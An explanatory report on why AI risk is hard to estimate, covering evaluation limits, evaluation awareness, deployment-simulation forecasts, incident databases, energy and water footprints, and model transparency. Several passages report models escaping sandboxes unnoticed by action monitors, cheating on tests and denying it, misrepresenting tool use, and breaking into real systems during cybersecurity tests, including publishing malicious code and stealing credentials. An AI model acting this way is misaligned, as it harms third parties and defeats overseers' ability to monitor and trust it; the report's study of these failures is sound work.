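Developers can monitor a model's actions instead of its reasoning, but AISI found that this also misses some misbehaviour. Its researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all episodes. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

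### From a test score to behaviour in use

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has long coped with this kind of ignorance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, a hospital could trust a model that nobody understands if it did well enough in tests. This is a strong argument, but it depends entirely on the tests. Drug trials have an advantage over tests of a language model because next year's patients will have much the same biology as the patients in the trial, whereas next year's notes may differ from the test notes in ways that no tester considered.

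Nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a model has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 fragments. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. An evaluation therefore covers only a sample, and its score indicates how the model will perform in use only if the sample resembles the inputs the model will receive and the score measures what matters in those cases.

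Testers can show that a model is able to do something with a single success, but to show that it will not do something, they have to generalise from cases in which it did not. AISI calls determining whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity "a significantly harder scientific problem" than determining what they can do.

A test sample can differ from real use because its cases come from somewhere else, which engineers call distribution shift. John Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 with networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. They also found that a network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about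 1% at the other two sites, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. Testing on more images from the original hospitals would not reveal this problem.

Small differences in how a message is written can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues took patients' messages and changed only features that should make no medical difference, for example by adding typing errors or extra spaces, or by making the language more hesitant or dramatic. The four language models they tested became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. An evaluation that used only neatly typed messages would have missed this, and the harm would have fallen on patients who type badly or write in a second language.

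A developer often cannot tell whether leaked test questions have inflated its own model's scores without writing a new test, because copies and paraphrases of the questions are scattered across the web pages that the model was trained on. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this inflation by writing more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems that matched a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models' accuracy hardly fell, so some public scores can still be informative even when questions have leaked.

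Even new and representative questions are of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A high score on such a task may show that the model found a way around it, rather than that it has the skill the testers meant to measure.

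*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, describes a loss of accuracy that mostly did not show up in standard tests. The researchers retrained five language models on conversations in which they had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on average and about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Yet their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, with one small exception. Models retrained to sound cold did not show the same loss of accuracy,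 so retraining alone does not explain it.

A developer could easily adjust its chatbot's tone in this way without expecting any effect on accuracy. Its usual tests would give the usual scores, and it would unknowingly release a model that makes more mistakes with unhappy users.

### Three hundred thousand calls to a medical assistant

Developers can address the limits of narrow tests by running a very large test that resembles real use. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), by Meenesh Bhimani and colleagues at Hippocratic AI, a company whose software talks to patients by phone, describes a test with more than 6,200 American clinicians, most of them nurses. The clinicians played patients in about 307,000 calls and flagged errors, which other reviewers then examined. The company corrected the system between versions, and the share of calls with correct medical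 advice rose above 99%.

This is much better evidence than an examination score. The callers could interrupt, change the subject and describe symptoms vaguely, and there were enough of them to expose fairly rare errors. But a nurse who plays a patient knows which symptoms matter and is not ill or frightened. The company also chose the scenarios and evaluated its own product.

Andrew Bean and colleagues compared how well language models identify medical conditions on their own and when members of the public use them, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group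 who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some people did not tell the model important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures they saw with people.

The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and none was Hippocratic AI's product, so the results don't refute the company's figures. The experiment does show that a model can score above 90% while the people using it score below 35%, a difference that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

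### When the model suspects a test

All these problems would arise even if a model responded the same way wherever it ran. Another arises when models distinguish test settings from real use, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that the model's text or internal activity represents the situation as a test. The term need not imply anything about consciousness.

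Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 95% of the tasks in an evaluation as tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.2% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%). If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use will be about 1.9%, almost ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developer's estimate of the 0.2% more precise.

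The recognition rates in this example are plausible. AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes that it might be in an evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. How often the suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did matters more for a safety assessment, and the 96% figure does not measure that.

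Evidence on the effect of such suspicion is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what would be expected if they were behaving better to impress the testers. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions.

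*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a small experiment on a newer model. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice describes the work as very tentative. The result is also compatible with the OpenAI study, because the added line revealed what the test was measuring as well as the fact that it was a test.

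Anthropic has also tried to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on one of the company's technical reports, the model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The model still misbehaved less often than two older Claude models whose suspicion had not been suppressed. This is some reassurance that its good test results were not only a performance, but it depends on the researchers having used interpretability methods, which have their own limits, to find and suppress the right internal activity.

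A model may behave well in a test because it was trained better or because it detects that it is being tested, and developers have no reliable way to rule out the second explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement about this after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains this.

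Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. When the researchers recreated the incident in simulation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

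Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show why that is sensible, and how late a developer can learn what its models have done. The instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The company noticed only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, that the scan had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, the record of which had been in the company's files for months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

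Developers also cannot easily tell whether evaluation awareness is declining. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, according to Forkast, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or written about its suspicions less often. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so a drop in written suspicion is, on its own, weak evidence that awareness is declining.

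### How much evaluations still predict

The best evidence that tests before release can still forecast a model's behaviour comes from a method that OpenAI built to avoid several of the problems above. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an existing model, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how many replacements contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, they repeated the count on its real conversations and compared the two rates.

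OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises results from about 1.3 million conversations. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. In 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before.

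The method also largely removed the cues that let a model recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers fixed the simulation's forecasts before seeing the real rates. Overall, those forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes that a developer most needs to know about.

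The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this case, much of the developer's ignorance about outputs seems to be an engineering problem that more work could reduce.

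OpenAI states that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the fictional hospital, with 20,000 discharges a year, a failure at that rate would occur about once in ten years. If 1,000 hospitals of the same size used the tool, it would occur about 100 times a year. For failures this rare, OpenAI still relies on tests that deliberately try to make the model fail, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

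The forecasts also apply only to the kind of use the conversations came from. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and all traffic through the API, which the hospital's vendor uses to reach the model. Outside researchers can run the method on public conversations, but less accurately. Forecasts made that way were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with recent data from OpenAI's own users. Forecasting how the model handles discharge letters would require replaying discharge notes, which its developer doesn't have.

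## What is unknown about effects on people and the natural environment?

Even a developer that could predict everything its model will write would not know what happens to the patients in a hospital that uses it. "Environmental impact" here covers both a system's effects on the setting in which it acts, such as a hospital ward or a computer network, and the people in it, and its use of electricity, water and materials, usually in a data centre far away. Nobody keeps a complete record of the harm that AI systems do to people. Data centres meter their electricity and water, but the companies that run them publish few of the readings, and even these companies have to decide how much to attribute to one answer from a chatbot.

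### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti and colleagues analyse AI risk using a scheme developed for earthquakes. It divides a risk into the hazard (the source of harm), the exposure (the people and property it could reach) and the vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). Any one of these can make a system high-risk. The hazard is high in software that manages road traffic, because a fault can kill people. A platform's recommendation software may do little to any single user, but its exposure can be high, since the largest platforms in the EU each have more than 45 million users a month. A care robot may have few users and mild faults but still need strict controls because its users are frail.

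The fictional hospital can estimate something under each heading because its tool does one job for patients the hospital knows. This is much harder for the developer of the general-purpose model inside the tool, who would have to list the model's uses before listing its hazards, and people find uses that no developer planned. Some misuse is easy to foresee, such as bypassing a model's safeguards to write malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to assign a probability even to this before the system is in wide use.

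People's exposure to AI systems changes quickly. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 50 million in 2023 and about 1 billion by mid-2026. A developer can count its accounts, but that count leaves out many of the people its model affects. For example, when a model writes a discharge letter that omits a halved dose, the error affects the patient and the family doctor who acts on the letter, even if neither has used the model.

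Vulnerability depends on who these people are and what they do with the output. A pharmacist who gets a wrong answer about a dose will probably notice, but a frightened parent may not. Vulnerability can also rise with the hazard. The language models that researchers retrained to sound warm made more mistakes when users expressed sadness, and a sad user may also be less likely to check the answer.

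An assessor who estimates the components separately can miss this link. Suppose that 90% of users get a wrong answer 1% of the time, and 1% of those errors hurt them. The other 10% get a wrong answer 3% of the time, and 20% of those errors hurt them. The chance of harm per use is then 0.069%. Multiplying the average error rate across users (1.2%) by the average chance across users that an error does harm (2.9%) gives 0.035%, about half as much.

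Assessors who don't trust a single probability can often give a range. Under severe uncertainty they can't defend even a range, and they may not be able to list the possible outcomes. Zanotti and colleagues argued in 2024 that general-purpose systems often put assessors in this position. That now seems too broad for common kinds of misbehaviour, since OpenAI has forecast the rates of several kinds to within a factor of about 1.5. But OpenAI counted bad replies in conversations, which doesn't measure how many people those replies hurt.

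### Why incident databases cannot yield a rate

Where harm is hard to predict, assessors might try to count it afterwards. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of cataloguing these events. By then, the database's editors had compiled more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 reports.

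The number of entries for a system depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × chance of harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose the database lists 20 incidents for each of two systems. People have used the first system 10 million times, and it has harmed one person per 50,000 uses, or 200 people, a tenth of whom appear in the database. People have used the second system a billion times, and it has harmed one person per 500,000 uses, or 2,000 people, a hundredth of whom appear in the database. The second system is ten times safer per use but has harmed ten times as many people, and a reader could not learn either fact from the database alone.

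No one knows what share of harms reaches the incident database, because its editors rely mainly on public material such as news reports and legal allegations. Journalists are more likely to cover the first crash of a self-driving car than the fiftieth, and hardly anyone will write about a poor hospital discharge letter. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because airlines count their flights. AI developers can count requests to their models, but the database has no matching count for each system and kind of use, so it can't be used to calculate how often use leads to harm.

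Even the number of incidents is partly an editorial choice. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues discuss whether to count this as one incident or one per family, and they cannot say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Other harms may be visible only across a population. One entry concerns YouTube's recommendation software, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual user was harmed.

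Establishing that an AI system caused an injury is even harder, because nobody can rerun events to check whether the injury would have happened without the system's behaviour. A patient on a blood thinner might have bled even if the letter had been correct. Comparing large groups of similar patients, with and without the tool, could show whether it raises the number of bleeds. But this requires a count of all the patients, including the unharmed ones, which an incident database doesn't have.

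Paeth and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable. They distinguish facts that are unavailable to the editors from facts that are unattainable. The configuration of a vendor's system may be unavailable because the vendor knows it but hasn't published it. The system's output on the day of an accident is unattainable if nobody logged it. Both gaps are epistemic, but only the first would shrink if companies disclosed more. The editors still think incident reporting is worthwhile, as it is in aviation and cybersecurity, where investigators also lack facts. One classification scheme for the database records whether each technical cause is known or only possible, so that later users do not treat a possible cause as a known one.

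The AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. These reports can reveal cases that no journalist has heard of, and they come from companies that hold the technical records, but they do not show how many times the models were used. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from the models themselves, so an ordinary error in a discharge letter would probably fall outside it.

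Paeth and colleagues expect gaps in incident reporting even where it is mandatory. Customers can modify a system in ways its developer cannot see, and logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

### When testers were wrong about the test's surroundings

Before July 2026, Anthropic had not noticed any of the four break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, although it had the records. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests.

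The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The machines had a live internet connection, which contradicted the instructions to the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environment. Neither company knew that the machines were online, even though the testers had the models' weights and complete transcripts.

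In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems.

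Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model found that it could win by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Registering there required an email address, so the model tried to buy a phone number to open an email account. That failed, but it eventually found a suitable free provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or less that it was online. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get into the company's database.

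The two organisations that Anthropic could reach before its first report had not detected the intrusions. Until the review, databases therefore had no news story to index, and Anthropic had nothing to report to an authority. Anthropic's general monitoring might not have helped with the worst case either. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

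The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500, but this rate is hard to use. The review counted runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic's search had missed some. An assessor would want to know how often a model breaks into real systems when it has a live connection and cannot finish its task by permitted means. The rate doesn't measure that, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

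Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had since restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence shown to the model. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

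Both explanations can be partly right. The break-ins would not have happened if the machines had been offline, and a more careful model would have stopped. Anthropic needed weeks to get this far, even with the transcripts, the weights and the ability to rerun the model, so a database editor with two news articles has little chance of establishing a cause. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

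The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 differed in that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its testers knew about the connection but were surprised by what the model did with it.

### What a footprint figure counts

Measuring electricity is easier than establishing who a system has harmed, but people who publish a figure for the environmental impact of a chatbot's answer still have to choose which activities to count. They might include training the model and the failed experiments before it. Running the model takes power for the AI chips, the ordinary processors beside them, the spare machines kept for busy periods, and the cooling. Manufacturing the hardware takes energy and metals. Data centres often use water for cooling, and power stations may use more. Emissions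 also depend on the source of the electricity.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, took readings from the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant and estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory beside them 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overhead 0.02 each. The estimate excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre. To match earlier studies' methods, they also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

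There is a similar choice about emissions. The grids that supplied Google's data centres in 2024 emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. If Google subtracts the clean power it bought, the figure falls to 94 grams. Multiplying the two energy figures by the two emission factors gives four answers for a prompt:

| Electricity included | Counting clean-power purchases (94 g/kWh) | Local grids only (345 g/kWh) |
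|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, most efficient data centres (0.10 Wh) | 0.009 g | 0.035 g |
| All machines and overhead (0.24 Wh) | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |

The largest estimate is almost nine times the smallest, and every input comes from Google. The company published 0.03 grams, which is the 0.023 in the table plus about 0.010 for the hardware and other direct emissions, rounded. Google's paper discloses both emission factors. The dispute is about whether buying clean power elsewhere should reduce the emissions a company reports for the power it actually draws.

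Water figures differ even more. In *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, the French developer Mistral AI describes a study of its model Mistral Large 2, commissioned from the consultancy Carbone 4. The study covered every stage from hardware manufacture through training to use. Training and 18 months of use together emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment of a large language model*.

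Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a typical response of 400 tokens (word fragments). Google reported 0.26 millilitres of water for a median prompt, about 170 times less. Google may well have more efficient machines, but its figure covers only cooling water in its own data centres, and a median prompt may need a much shorter answer than Mistral's typical response. The published figures do not show how much of the difference each of these factors explains.

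### Comparing the figures per query

Several independent estimates of energy use are close to the companies' own. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft Research study, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient data centres, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It also found that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed unrealistic operating conditions. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled the computation from published network designs and hardware specifications and got a median of 0.297 Wh. Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, mentions a much higher outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt, made without OpenAI's internal data.

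| Who gives the figure | Energy per query | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | 0.24 Wh | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025, without training |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | 0.34 Wh | "Average" ChatGPT query, June 2025, boundary not stated |
| Microsoft Research | 0.31 Wh | Median query in an efficient large-scale service |
| Garland and Heneghan | 0.297 Wh median, 0.797 Wh mean | Modelled mix of chat, documents, code and reasoning, without training |
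| Ostrovsky (Epoch AI) | About 0.6 Wh | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development energy |

The medians are close enough to suggest that a short text query to a large service in 2025 or 2026 takes a few tenths of a watt-hour. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures cover different mixes of queries. For Google's "median prompt", Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average rather than the median of individual prompts.

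A median is also the wrong number for working out a total. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the mean is 2.7 times the median, because the most demanding 10% of requests use 58% of the electricity. A request to solve a hard problem takes about 20 times as much energy as an ordinary chat request. One message can set off several calls to an AI model when software agents search, plan and check their work.

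Garland and Heneghan applied this to an Australian university with 20,000 students, where staff and students send about 17.2 million messages a year. Multiplying that number by the median energy per message gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, but their full model gives 17.3, which is 3.4 times as much. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents, the ratio rises to 15.

The estimate of 17.3 megawatt-hours has a range of 3.1 to 47.1 because the design of the provider's model, what people use it for and how often are unknown. Chance differences between requests add almost nothing to the range. If individual requests had a standard deviation of 3 Wh (an invented figure), the total for 19 million calls would vary by only about 13 kilowatt-hours, less than 0.1%. More requests don't average out the other unknowns because, as with System B's hidden flaw, the same unknown affects every use. The medians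 from Garland and Heneghan's model match the published ones, and its predicted speeds were within a factor of two in 12 of 13 hardware tests that they had set aside. But they assumed the mix of tasks and the number of agent calls, so the totals are better read as scenarios than as measurements.

A large uncertainty can matter little to a decision. At one call per letter, the fictional hospital's 20,000 discharge letters would use 4.8 kilowatt-hours a year by Google's figure, about 17 by Garland and Heneghan's mean for tasks that retrieve documents, and 800 if each letter needed 40 Wh. The highest estimate is over 160 times the lowest, but it is only about as much electricity as an average American household uses in four weeks. The hospital has better reasons than electricity use to accept or reject the tool. An organisation that plans to run thousands of agents around the clock needs a good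 estimate more.

### Gaps in disclosure and gaps in method

Companies could fill some of the gaps by publishing what they already know. Altman gave the figure of 0.34 Wh without explaining what it includes or how OpenAI calculated it. Outsiders can't inspect the weights or hardware settings of closed models, so *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) tests whether response time can stand in for energy use. Response time is useful when nothing better is available, but a busy server can also slow an answer down. Garland and Heneghan ask providers to publish the mean energy for each type of task, the number of calls a typical request triggers, and the location of the data centres.

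Some providers are closer to this than others. Google Cloud gives customers emissions figures for their own accounts, including their use of the Gemini API. When Garland and Heneghan wrote, Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software did not include Copilot, the software's AI assistant.

Full disclosure would still leave questions of method, such as how to divide the energy for training among a model's answers. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies with estimates, so someone has to decide whether to count abandoned experiments. The share per answer also depends on how many answers the model eventually produces, which nobody knows while it is still in service. A training footprint of 10,000 tonnes adds one gram to each answer if there are 10 billion of them, but only a tenth of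 a gram if there are 100 billion.

Figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in one year. The product and its users also changed that year, and a fall in energy per prompt does not imply a fall in total energy use. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Data centres still produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for part of that.

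Local effects can be serious even when the global share is small. A footprint per query cannot capture them because it roughly measures the size of the hazard and leaves out exposure and vulnerability. A litre of cooling water matters more in a drought-prone valley than beside a large river. Effects on electricity bills are hard to determine even with public price data. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the US mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centre construction, while some industry observers blamed faulty demand forecasts.

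Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power the data centre where it trained its model Grok 4. The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many people live downwind, how long they breathe the gas and how many already have asthma. The same turbines in an empty desert would emit as much per query but affect far fewer people.

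## Why do deployers lack model access and data?

To estimate how often its discharge tool will harm someone, the fictional hospital would start with what it received when it bought the tool, which is usually an interface, some documents and a contract. The interface may be a button in the record software that turns a patient's notes into a draft. This gives staff black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they could also inspect the model's weights and internal activity.

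The main document about the model is its model card, or a system card if it also covers the surrounding filters and tools. In it, the developer typically describes the model's purpose, its scores on common tests and some of its risks. The hospital can usually download the card if the vendor reveals which model is in the tool. But the developer wrote the card for customers in every industry, so it probably doesn't mention discharge letters. The contract covers price, permitted uses, data protection and liability, and may let the vendor change the product without asking the hospital.

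### What is missing from the estimate

The estimate for the blood-thinner case combined the chances that something was omitted, that the hospital doctor missed the omission, that nobody caught it later and that it harmed the patient. The hospital's lack of model access and data mostly affects the first two and how long the estimate holds.

| What the hospital lacks | What it could do with it | Part of the estimate it blocks |
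|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep one version of the model and rerun a bad draft | Whether last month's omission rate still applies |
| Training data | Check whether the model learned from notes like its own | Where omissions are likely to be more common |
| Test data and full results | Recalculate the vendor's score for its own patients | The omission rate |
| Known failures | Tell doctors what to check | The chance that a doctor misses an omission |
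| Notice of changes | Test a new version before staff use it | The period the estimate covers |

The weights would be useful mainly for keeping the model unchanged, which either the hospital or its vendor could do. Someone investigating in September why a letter went wrong in May might find that the model that produced it is no longer available through the API. With a copy, they could run it again on the same notes. Few hospitals could do much more with the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Even its developer can explain little of what happens inside it.

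With the training data, hospital staff could identify which of their notes are unlike anything the model has learned from and test those first, but they could not work out the model's omission rate from that data.

Full test results could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the vendor advertises that 98% of drafts were complete in a test on 500 patients' notes. The hospital assumes an omission rate of 2% and expects 0.4 injuries a year. The vendor's unpublished results show one incomplete draft among the 450 patients who stayed less than a week and nine among the 50 who stayed longer, a rate of 18% for the longer stays. If half of the hospital's own patients have long stays, its omission rate will be about 9%, and it should expect 1.8 injuries a year. These figures are invented, but the hospital could find a difference like this from a single table of results by length of stay.

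A list of known failures would help the doctors who read the drafts. If other customers have reported that the tool drops dose changes typed into the nursing notes, doctors can check those notes before they sign. If this halved the share of omissions they miss, it would also halve the expected injuries.

### How much developers publish

Most of what developers tell customers under contract is confidential, but researchers can measure what developers make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which others build products. A company could earn one point for each of 100 kinds of information it made public. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 concern how people use it and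 how the company handles problems.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or contest the results, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points, and a middle group of seven, which includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36. The companies' openness also varied by topic:

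| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power used for training | 26% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release, including versions and terms of use | 69% |
| Safeguards and guidance for downstream use | 75% |

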